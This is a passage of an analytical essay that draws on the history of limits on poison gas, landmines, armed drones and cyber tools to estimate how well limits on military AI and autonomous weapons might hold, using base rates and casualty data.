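Retaliation therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Another part may be that gas was of little use to an army, since it drifts with the wind and troops with masks can survive it. Scharre and Lamberth see this as the key difference between the two world wars. By the second, they argue, governments knew that gas would do little to decide a battle and that its main effect would be to bring retaliation. Britain planned to rely on explosives even on its own beaches, and to save gas for captured ports, where dockworkers would have less protection. In 1915, by contrast,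 nobody knew how limited gas would prove, and generals were desperate to break the stalemate. Still, it's easy to exaggerate how obvious the limits of gas were by 1939. Haldane had predicted that an army with plenty of mustard gas could advance two or three miles a day.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price gave more weight to stigma. He argued that neither the cruelty of gas nor its military failings can explain why people singled it out from other terrible weapons. On this view, the 1899 declaration mattered even though it failed, because it marked gas as a separate and illegitimate kind of weapon. Leaders then had to justify using gas in a way they never had to justify using high explosive.

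The Literary Digest's *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915) reported nearly universal condemnation of gas in the Allied countries six weeks after Ypres. But Britain was using gas itself by that autumn, so revulsion alone did not prevent its use. Revulsion may have had a slower effect by discouraging armies from preparing for gas warfare. Haldane complained that in about 1922 the British army had stopped teaching every soldier to defend against gas because officers disliked the subject, although he blamed their dislike of chemistry rather than any moral objection.

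One war doesn't provide enough evidence to separate these explanations, which probably reinforced each other. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each, because they have different implications for other weapons. If fear of retaliation was decisive, armies should observe limits against equals but not against enemies too weak to retaliate. If gas wasn't useful enough, its record is a poor guide to any weapon that armies find they need.

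### 1998: a treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them. It also created an inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

By the end of the 1980s, two states had clearly used lethal gas in war since 1945: Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used it in the Iran–Iraq war, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker. Iraq also gassed Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, killing thousands. These civilians had none of the protection that had kept death rates low in Haldane's figures.

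Two users in 53 years is a rate of 0.038 a year. If new users turn up independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more within 25 years is

1 − e^(−0.038 × 25) ≈ 61%.

Counting the American use of tear gas in Vietnam brings the number of users to three and raises the estimate to about 76%. A forecaster might have lowered that estimate because of the new treaty, or raised it because some states had not joined.

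Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Yet members had destroyed 99% of their declared stockpiles by 2022, according to Scharre and Lamberth, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. A forecaster should count the convention as one of the most successful arms treaties ever if the question was how many tons would remain, but as a failure if it was whether every member would obey.

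Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. Inspectors had long doubted its declaration, but the new government found the missing raw materials and munitions only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the government also found another production facility, and that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that a first missile was destroyed in November.

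In Ukraine the dispute is mostly about tear gas. The convention allows police to use it against rioters but bans it as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the OPCW called both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog* article. That November its laboratories found the tear gas CS in a grenade and a soil sample from a position near the village of Illinka. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024) described this as the first confirmation from an area of active fighting. The OPCW (2025) examined nine more samples after three incidents in October 2024, and another OPCW report (2025) covered an incident in February 2025.

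These visits identified the substance but not who had used it. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the teams had no mandate to say where the grenades came from, and that Russia questioned the chain of custody. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own report, which blamed Russian troops for the Illinka attack. *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy said that the report relied on a fabricated Telegram post.

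Ukraine counts more than 14,000 Russian uses of tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Officials from 34 countries and the EU have called on Russia to stop. Western intelligence services found that Russian forces were using the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. CS, a tear gas, rarely kills anyone by itself, so by Haldane's measure it would be one of the most humane weapons in the war, even though using it this way leads to soldiers being shot.

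### What carries over to AI

As with gas in 1915, armies are still learning what AI can do and worry that a rival will find out first. False reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have contributed to Germany's fear of French gas. Scharre and Lamberth expect a similar problem with AI, because armed forces that see it as a "game-changing" technology will be reluctant to put parts of it off limits. If fear of retaliation is what restrained the use of gas, its history is also a reason to expect limits on AI weapons to hold better between well-matched states than in wars against rebels or weak neighbours.

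The military value of AI is a reason to expect less restraint than with chemical weapons. States gave up gas after learning that they could fight well without it, but software that finds targets faster may be much harder to give up. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco writes for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

The most important difference, though, is that gas is easy to define. Soldiers on both sides can understand a "no gas" rule and can usually tell when someone breaks it. Autonomous weapons still lack an agreed definition. They are also harder to inspect. Trabucco points out that inspectors could count and destroy chemical stockpiles, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces. A bomb that chooses its own target may look just like one that doesn't, and a state could change the software after an inspection.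 Chemists can find CS in a soil sample weeks after an attack, but there is no equivalent test for whether a person or a program picked the target.

Even gas is hard to regulate where the rule depends on the purpose. Police may fire tear gas that soldiers may not, and it is the gas that armies are now accused of using. Much military AI poses the same problem because it also has civilian uses. The record of gas is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to a general limit on military AI. It is a better guide to a narrow ban on something people can see, such as Scharre and Lamberth's example of a ban on all small armed drones, whatever software they carry.

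## The record of landmines

Of the older weapons, landmines are the most similar to autonomous weapons, because in both cases no person approves the attack. States have been trying to limit mines since 1980, long enough to see how well such limits hold in peacetime and when states are threatened.

The law on mines already depends on whether a person triggers the weapon. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines that explode when someone comes near or touches them, but it allows a soldier to set off the same explosive by remote control. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) gives the example of the Russian MOB, which can be set off either way. The treaty therefore bans using it with a tripwire. A treaty that required a person to approve every attack would draw much the same line for drones, and compliance would be just as hard to check.

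Landmines differ from autonomous weapons in what they do after someone activates them. A mine can't tell a soldier from a child, while an autonomous weapon has software that sorts targets, even if badly, and a fault in that software would be present in every weapon that uses it. Mines are therefore probably a better guide to the politics of limiting autonomous weapons than to how many civilians those weapons would kill.

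### From rules on use to a ban

States agreed on the first modern rules for landmines in 1980, in Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocol kept mines legal but regulated their use. Armies could not use mines against civilians or place them indiscriminately, and they had to record the location of minefields planned in advance.

These rules did little good. They covered wars between states, but armies and rebels laid many of the mines of the 1980s and early 1990s during civil wars in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. The protocol had no inspectors. It also relied on soldiers to lay mines carefully, but much of the harm came years later, when farmers and children walked over ground the soldiers had left.

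States amended the CCW's landmine protocol in 1996. The new version covered civil wars and required antipersonnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. At least 90% of mines delivered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to disable enough of the rest that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. Armies could still lay long-lasting mines by hand if they fenced, marked and guarded the area. The CCW worked by consensus, so any state that wanted to keep its mines could block a complete ban.

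Supporters of a ban then held separate talks, led by Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, in which no single state had a veto. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines under any circumstances. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. The treaty has no official inspectors, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private organisations, tracks compliance in its yearly Monitor. The treaty also inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, as the mine-clearance charity MAG has noted. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, and unexploded ones lie on the ground much like mines.

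The states with the largest armies, the United States, Russia, China and India, never joined the mine ban, which is the stricter treaty. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the UN in 2024 that they supported its humanitarian aims but that their security needs kept them out. Russia, India, Pakistan, South Korea, Israel and the United States accepted the weaker 1996 rules. Negotiators on autonomous weapons may well face the same choice between a mild rule that the main military powers accept and a strict one that they ignore.

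### Members, stockpiles and casualties

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, published on 24 November 2026, counts 162 members of the Mine Ban Treaty (Rising, 2026, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, Associated Press). According to the previous edition, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, which totalled more than 55 million mines. Clearance continues, and in 2025 teams destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres of land, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

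Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, then climbed to about 7,000 in 2020. They dipped, then rose again to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. At least 1,955 people died in 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), and 84% of all casualties were civilians.

These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's success because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, and by improvised mines, which are mostly the work of rebel groups. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, compared with 1,540 from factory-made antipersonnel mines. Casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020, however, and were the highest since 2011. About half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. In Syria the number rose by more than 50% as people went home after the Assad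 government fell, so mines can do some of their worst damage after the fighting ends.

### Smart mines and their failure rates

The United States relied heavily on a technical solution, the "smart" mine, which destroys itself after a set time, usually 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If that fails, its battery is supposed to die within 120 days. The Pentagon made an unusually precise claim of humane effect, putting the reliability of the first mechanism at 99.99% and of the second at 99.999%. If the two fail independently, only one mine in a billion would stay live.

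GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, compared the claimed failure rate of 0.01% with what happened in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces reported using about 118,000 smart mines, so at that rate about 12 should have failed to destroy themselves. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

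The Department of Defense objected that the draft review contained factual errors and speculation, and it questioned the contractor's data in particular. The objection had merit for one type of mine. The contractor listed 746 duds of an artillery-fired antitank model that the services had no record of firing, and the services reported only 432 artillery-fired antitank mines of any kind. GAO could not resolve the conflict, but it replied that the department had offered no better figures and had used the same contractor's data in its own study of cleanup costs. A department project manager who visited the site had also found the work thorough.

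The main result holds even without the artillery mines. The contractor found 1,046 duds from the Gator, a mine dropped by aircraft, and American forces reported dropping 116,770 Gators during the war. Even if all of them fell in that one sector, the failure rate was 0.9%, ninety times the claimed 0.01%. The services may have dropped more than they recorded, but a rate of 0.01% would require more than ten million Gators, and they took only 2.2 million mines of all types to the Gulf.

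The Pentagon based its confidence on tests in which it set out almost 67,000 smart mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none was still live afterwards. But those tests were the wrong reference class for a war in a desert. Army manuals warned that the mines became less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and hard surfaces, and one manual from 1998 said that 2% to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended.

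A dud isn't always dangerous, either. In a test of another smart mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a dud that could still explode. The contractor's staff nonetheless treated the duds in Kuwait as hazardous, and some reported seeing what they thought were Gators explode on their own more than a year after the war. Smart mines are probably much safer for civilians than mines that last for decades, but much less safe than the Pentagon claimed. Until its timer runs out, a smart mine is also no better than an old one at distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

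Some American officers were reluctant to use mines on ground their troops might have to cross, and army units drove through Gator minefields that no one had told them about. GAO received no evidence that the 118,000 mines had killed or slowed any enemy soldiers or destroyed any equipment.

### The ban under threat

By the end of 2024, no country had left the Mine Ban Treaty. A forecaster who counted 26 calendar years without a withdrawal and applied Laplace's rule of succession would have put the chance that a country would leave in 2025 at (0 + 1) / (26 + 2), or about 4%.

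There was evidence both for and against countries near Russia leaving the mine ban. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and was using at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine there. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it left on 6 March 2025. A group of Finnish politicians and former officials was campaigning for Finland to leave the mine ban. But in January 2024 Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving, and their commander said that more modern weapons could do the job better. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing.

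Three months later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April. The treaty requires six months' notice, so Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

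Ukraine is a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, but its withdrawal would not take effect while it is at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. Its government argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, since Ukraine had joined while relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the treaty has no provision for suspension and was written for wartime, including wars of aggression. The Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine is using antipersonnel mines, but as of its 2025 edition it had not been able to establish on what scale.

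Some of Ukraine's mines came from the United States, which had stopped exporting them in 1992. In June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to use or transfer antipersonnel mines except in connection with the defence of South Korea. Despite that promise, it announced two shipments to Ukraine in November and December 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to replace the 2022 policy and lift its geographical limits. A new administration can easily cancel a pledge that the previous one made by itself.

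### Two base rates for the same treaty

When the five countries gave notice, the treaty had or was about to have 166 members. The share that left depends heavily on which of those members a forecaster counts:

| Reference class | Members | Left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 166 | 5 | 3% |
| Members with a land border with Russia | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| All other members | 158 | 0 | 0% |

The eight neighbours are Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Belarus and Ukraine. If Ukraine's suspension counts as leaving, the share that has left rises to six in eight, or 75%. Only Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally, have neither left the treaty nor suspended it.

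The first row shows that the ban is among the sturdier agreements in arms control, but the second shows that most members that came under serious threat gave it up. A forecaster estimating whether a typical country will abandon a ban on autonomous weapons should start near 3%. That figure would be badly misleading for a country that expects an invasion.

The 63% should also be treated with caution, because anyone choosing this class today already knows which states left, although their ministers did give the threat from Russia and Belarus as the reason. The class could reasonably include Japan, Kuwait, Moldova and the Philippines, which also have a stronger neighbour to worry about. None of them has left, so adding them lowers the share to 5 in 12, or 42%.

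The five decisions to leave weren't independent. Four of the countries acted together, and if their joint decision counts as one case, there were two exits among five neighbour cases, or 40%. A forecaster could defend any estimate from about 40% to 75% for the chance that a threatened member leaves. Even 40% is more than ten times the exit rate for the whole treaty. Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 list of arms control attempts, a common starting point for later estimates in this field, was finished before any of these exits.

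### Did the ban work, or was it easy to keep?

One reading is that the ban reduced harm for decades and that the withdrawals don't undo this. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines that no one can now lay or sell. Finland, despite its long border with Russia, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, which it can't recover by leaving. Some governments also kept to the ban while fighting. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, armed groups laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, and the Monitor did not list any of their governments as having used them.

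The treaty's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Casualties fell after 1999 partly because wars in places such as Angola ended, and they would probably have fallen somewhat without a treaty. No one knows how many of the 55 million mines armies would have laid.

The other reading is that the ban held mainly where armies didn't need mines. States that expected to need them mostly didn't join, so the high compliance rate comes from a self-selected group. The ten governments were fighting rebels, against whom minefields are of limited use, not an invading army. When members bordering Russia began to fear an invasion, most of them left the treaty.

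But the second reading doesn't fit the withdrawals perfectly. Finland's armed forces wrote in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. The Latvian and Estonian commanders took a similar view in 2024. Mines had not become much more useful by the following spring, but politicians seem to have become less willing to accept the risk of giving up any weapon. If so, a weapon's low military value does less to protect a limit on it than the history of gas might suggest, and a ban on autonomous weapons, which armies value far more, would be under greater strain in the same situation.

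The next few years should provide better evidence. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will produce antipersonnel mines again, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Europe was planning for the mines' return. If these countries keep the mines in storage and lay them only if Russia attacks, part of the restraint will have lasted beyond their membership in the treaty. If they mine their borders in peacetime, or if Norway also leaves, the case for the second reading will be much stronger.

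## The record of armed drones

The crew of an armed drone usually watches the target on a screen before firing, whereas a soldier who lays a mine seldom sees whom it kills. Officials have long argued that watching the target first makes drones unusually humane. Almost all the drones in this record had a person at the controls, so they are good evidence about what armed forces do with a precise weapon but weaker evidence about machines that choose their own targets.

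### From surveillance to routine strikes

The United States first used the Predator drone for surveillance. Around 2000, the CIA was hunting for Osama bin Laden but could never track him long enough to call in bombers or cruise missiles, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit that tracked American strikes. Arming the drone with anti-tank missiles removed the delay of waiting for them. There was also a humanitarian argument for armed drones, because lawyers could watch the live video and the crew could hold fire until bystanders had left.

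Strikes were rare at first. *Obama's drone war* (Purkis and Searle) counts 57 in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under George W. Bush and 563, mostly by drones, under Barack Obama, who ordered more in his first year than Bush had in eight. The range of targets also widened. Officials spoke of killing known terrorists, but the CIA also carried out "signature strikes", which targeted men whose names it didn't know because of how they behaved. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) gives the example of young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp.

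Official claims became bolder as the strikes multiplied. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that there had not been "a single collateral death" in a year. Lawfare compared this with the Bureau's estimates of 84 to 193 civilian casualties in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011. In May 2013 Obama said that conventional airpower and missiles were "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties, as Common Dreams (2013) reported.

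In the same speech, Obama also pledged restraint, saying that before any strike there must be near certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. Common Dreams' *Obama Frames Covert Drone War as Necessary Evil* (2013) quotes him calling this "the highest standard we can set".

### What happened to the near certainty standard

The older rule, "reasonable certainty", had allowed some civilian deaths. Under the new rule, "near certainty", officials could approve a strike outside a war zone only if the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture wasn't feasible, and they were nearly certain that they had identified the target correctly and that no civilian would be hurt. The government set no numerical threshold for "near certainty" and judged its own compliance.

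The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reported that the guidance did not apply to Pakistan, where the United States had carried out 44 of its 96 strikes since the speech. CFR estimated that those 44 strikes killed one civilian, while the 52 strikes elsewhere killed 25. Since far fewer civilians died where the guidance did not apply, it is hard to credit the document itself with the improvement.

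Each new president since then has changed the rules. Donald Trump's version, published as *Trump Admin Standards for Drone Strikes 2017* (2017), still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but allowed officials to propose variations. Joe Biden suspended it on his first day in office. According to Gulf News, Biden's review found that the exceptions had often lowered the standard to reasonable certainty for adult men, while keeping near certainty for women and children. Someone who read only the text of the Trump rules would have missed this change in practice.

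In October 2022 Biden restored the near-certainty standard and required the president's approval for strikes everywhere except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis 2023). Trump rescinded that policy on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his first-term rules. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) also lists "precision strikes" in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific against drug traffickers, whom the administration had designated as terrorists. Not all of the strikes it lists involved drones, but they show how a policy written for one kind of enemy can be extended to another.

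### Why the counts differ

In July 2016 the Obama administration published its own total for strikes outside war zones. The *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, put civilian deaths far below the counts of outside trackers such as the Bureau, the Long War Journal, and New America. New America, a Washington think tank, separately lists people it can't classify.

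| Count | What it covers | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 473 strikes outside war zones, 2009–2015 | 64–116 |
| Long War Journal | Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Obama | 212 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | The government's period and countries | 380–801 |
| New America | Pakistan only, 2004–2018 | About 245–303, plus 211–328 of unknown status |

The US government and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism roughly agree on how many people died, and disagree mostly about who they were. The government's minimum for all deaths was 2,436 and the Bureau's was 2,753 (*Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau*, 2016).

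ODNI argued that it had intercepts, video and informants that outsiders lacked, and that armed groups planted false stories in the local press. It counted any member of a group fighting the United States as a combatant, even if neighbours knew that person as a civilian. It denied treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant and said it counted people whose status was unclear as non-combatants.

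The trackers relied mainly on news reports, often conflicting, from areas largely closed to journalists. But they had some evidence from the ground. The Bureau interviewed villagers in Pakistan and found that 12 strikes had killed 57 civilians, and the Associated Press found 56 civilians among the dead in ten strikes. The civilian deaths in these two small samples add up to nearly the government's maximum for seven years in several countries, although both samples may include some of the same strikes, and reporters probably went where they had heard of civilian deaths.

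Signature strikes are the best reason to distrust the official figure of 116 civilian deaths. Analysts who didn't know a man's identity before killing him couldn't learn it from a video of the explosion. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, said of reports that listed a dozen dead insurgents, "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks." The true number of civilian deaths is therefore probably much higher, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The Columbia Human Rights Clinic examined the trackers' methods and warned that their estimates could also be too low.

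The gap between the two counts narrowed as the government carried out fewer strikes and took more care with them. According to Purkiss, the government reported one non-combatant killed in 53 strikes in 2016, while the Bureau recorded four to six civilians killed in 49. In 2019 Trump revoked the order that required the government to report its figures each year. A forecaster who had planned to use those figures to settle a question could then no longer have done so.

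### Are drones more humane than the alternatives?

"Precise" can mean that a missile lands where the crew aimed it, that the blast is small, or that the person it kills is a legitimate target. L'Homme and Perez argue in *War in moderation* that official talk of precision, from the Gulf War to AI targeting, blurs these meanings. An American strike in Pakistan shows why the difference matters. The missiles destroyed the intended house, but they also killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, two Western hostages whom al-Qaeda was holding inside.

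The strongest evidence against Obama's comparison came from the military's own classified data. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US armed forces, studied air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Just Security reported that drone attacks were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by crewed aircraft. Attacks that harmed civilians harmed about the same number with either type of aircraft, according to the wording quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Only a summary of the study is public, so outsiders can't check whether the drones had harder targets. CNA blamed failures elsewhere in the targeting process rather than the aircraft.

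Public data seemed to confirm that drones killed more civilians per strike than crewed aircraft. CFR divided official counts of civilian deaths by official counts of strikes and got 0.19 civilians killed per drone strike in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, more than twenty times the 0.009 per airstrike in Iraq and Syria, where most of the aircraft had crews.

Barela and Plaw, writing for E-International Relations, gave several reasons to distrust such comparisons. Crewed aircraft in Iraq and Syria often attacked fighters holding a front line, while drones were used against people who lived among civilians. The "drone" figures also included deaths from other weapons, such as a salvo of cruise missiles that killed as many as 41 civilians in Yemen in 2009. The official count for Iraq and Syria was also far from complete. It listed 41 civilian deaths when Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm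 from bombing, had counted 1,422.

Using outside counts for both campaigns lowers the ratio from twenty to about seven. The Bureau's minimum of 380 civilian deaths in 473 drone strikes is about 0.8 per strike, and Airwars' 1,422 in roughly 12,900 strikes is about 0.11. This still compares seven years of drone strikes with two years of bombing, and most of the civilian deaths from drones came before 2011. Barela and Plaw compared only the period since August 2014 and found that drones did better, though they thought the data too thin for a firm conclusion either way.

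The best evidence in favour of drones compares earlier drone strikes with later ones. Raman and colleagues looked in the Bureau's data on Pakistan for a sudden change when the near certainty standard came in. They placed the change in July 2011, almost two years before the speech, because officials told them that the tighter rules were already in use by then and because the data showed a break.

| Pakistan | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
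|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilians killed (midpoint of estimates) | 607 | 90 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Raman and colleagues estimated that the standard saved 320 civilians. A rougher calculation gives a similar answer, since 167 strikes at the old rate would have killed about 385 people rather than 90. However, choosing a cutoff partly because the data show a break there makes a test more likely to find an effect. The effect also loses statistical significance in the most cautious version of the model with a four-year window, and it doesn't appear as a sudden change in the figures for individual strikes. Better intelligence or different targets could explain some of the fall.

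The drop is too large to dismiss. The aircraft were much the same before and after 2011, so most of the improvement presumably came from changes in how people chose targets and decided when to fire. A drone lets a force wait before firing, which a fast jet often can't do, but the force still has to choose to wait.

### More strikes, fewer deaths per strike

A weapon can kill fewer civilians per use and still kill more in total if it is used more often. By the Bureau's figures, 58 strikes under Bush killed 174 civilians, or three per strike. Under Obama, 563 strikes killed at least 384, or about 0.7 per strike. The rate fell by more than three quarters, but the total more than doubled. At the lower rate, about 255 strikes would have killed as many civilians as Bush's 58.

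Whether the extra strikes did more harm than good depends on what would have happened without them. If each one replaced a bombing raid or a ground invasion, drones may have saved lives overall. Obama argued that doing nothing would let terrorists kill far more civilians. Raman and colleagues describe a moral hazard in which leaders approve more attacks because their own soldiers run no risk. Obama also conceded that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy", which suggests that at least some of the attacks would not have happened without drones, though no one has a good estimate of how many.

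### Why export controls failed

The main international restriction on the spread of drones was the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is an informal agreement among exporters, with no inspectors or penalties. Members promised to refuse almost all sales of missiles and drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

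The American Reaper exceeds both limits, so the rule slowed some American exports. But China never joined, and it sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down, such as Jordan. Turkey joined but could still export its Bayraktar TB2 widely, because that drone carries only about 150 kilograms. In 2020, partly to win back customers, the Trump administration reinterpreted the rule so that slower drones no longer faced near-automatic refusal.

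The regime targeted long-range delivery of heavy warheads, but armed drones proved useful without long range or a heavy payload. A small quadcopter made from hobby parts carries a few kilograms for perhaps 20 kilometres. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls the strategist Colin Gray's 1996 warning that weapons based on commercial technology would spread especially fast. A limit on AI based on model size or the number of chips could fail in the same way if smaller systems prove good enough for combat.

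### Cheap drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies use drones by the million, many of them "first-person-view" models that a pilot wearing goggles steers into the target. Wirtz cites figures from Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that one drone can cost $500 and ten can immobilise a $10 million tank. The promise to wait for bystanders to leave was made in a different war. When President Volodymyr Zelensky created a separate drone force in February 2024, its stated job was to repel assaults and destroy Russian troops and equipment on a large scale.

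Milley and Schmidt credited drones with two thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed. The usual estimate is that drones cause about 70% of casualties on both sides, a figure that Roman Kostenko, who chairs the defence committee of Ukraine's parliament, gave the New York Times in March 2025. Kostenko is not a neutral source, and drone hits may be overcounted because drones, unlike shells, film their hits. Drones are also more effective after artillery has forced infantry to take cover and damaged jamming equipment, so crediting each death to one weapon is partly arbitrary. Still, drones are very likely the leading cause of battlefield casualties.

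The figures for civilians are firmer because UN monitors verify each case, though they have little access to occupied territory. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 from February 2022 to April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), or about ten deaths a month. In October 2026, they killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

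Those 448 people were 19% of all civilian casualties that month. Missiles and long-range drones caused 55%, and glide bombs 18%. Short-range drones have done more harm in some other months. The Kyiv Independent reported that they killed more civilians than any other weapon in March 2026. All weapons together killed 2,957 civilians in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 2,127 in the same months of 2025.

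If the 70% estimate is roughly right, short-range drones account for a much larger share of military casualties than of civilian ones. Defenders of the humane claim could cite this difference, but it doesn't show what shells would have done in the same places, because many civilians have fled the areas these drones can reach and missiles hit crowded cities far behind the front.

The monitors also documented drone operators deliberately attacking civilians in cars, on bicycles and on foot, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Better cameras made these attacks worse, because pilots can use the video to chase a cyclist as well as to recognize one and hold fire.

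### What drones predict for AI, and whether they are one case

Wirtz writes that no one in the mid-1990s predicted that the United States would use drones to hunt individual terrorists. In 2005, hardly anyone would have guessed that "drone" would soon also mean a $500 munition. A new weapon's stated purpose has been a poor guide to its later use, and forecasters should expect this to be true of AI as well, even when armed forces introduce it for a narrow task with careful review.

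The drone record also suggests forecasting the harm per attack from AI separately from the number of attacks. If software halves the rate at which a force hits the wrong people, total civilian harm falls only if the force makes fewer than twice as many attacks. One of the main attractions of such software is that it finds targets faster, which could lead to more attacks. Claims about accuracy cover only the harm per attack. A pledge about how to use the software might reduce that harm further, but the near certainty standard gives reason to doubt that the pledge would outlast the government that made it.

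A good objection to this analysis is that "armed drones" covers two cases too different to average. In Pakistan, the United States carried out a few hundred strikes, with lawyers advising and no enemy air defences. In Ukraine, two armies are fighting from trenches with cheap drones derived more from hobby aircraft than from the Predator. The American strikes came with a humanitarian promise that can be checked, but the use of drones in Ukraine mostly did not.

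Whether the two drone wars count as one case or two makes little difference to some forecasts. Drone use became routine in both, so Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that use of the next such weapon will become routine if they count as one case, and 75% if they count as two. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts of civilian harm. Pakistan after 2011 is the better comparison for a decision-support system that a well-supervised force uses against a weak enemy, and Ukraine is better for cheap autonomous weapons in a war that either side might lose. A forecaster who can't tell which of these situations a question is about should rewrite the question.

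## The record of cyber tools

A cyber tool is software that a state uses to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's computers. Military AI is also software, so cyber tools are a natural case for testing forecasts about military AI. Experts also made famous public predictions about cyber war before there was much of it, so no one has to reconstruct what a forecaster might have thought at the time.

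### Predictions of cyber war

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, RAND Corporation analysts Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) popularised the idea of cyberwar and suggested that it might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg was to the twentieth. They imagined small, mobile forces making much larger armies surrender "with little loss of life on either side", because the smaller force could see the whole battlefield and its enemy could not.

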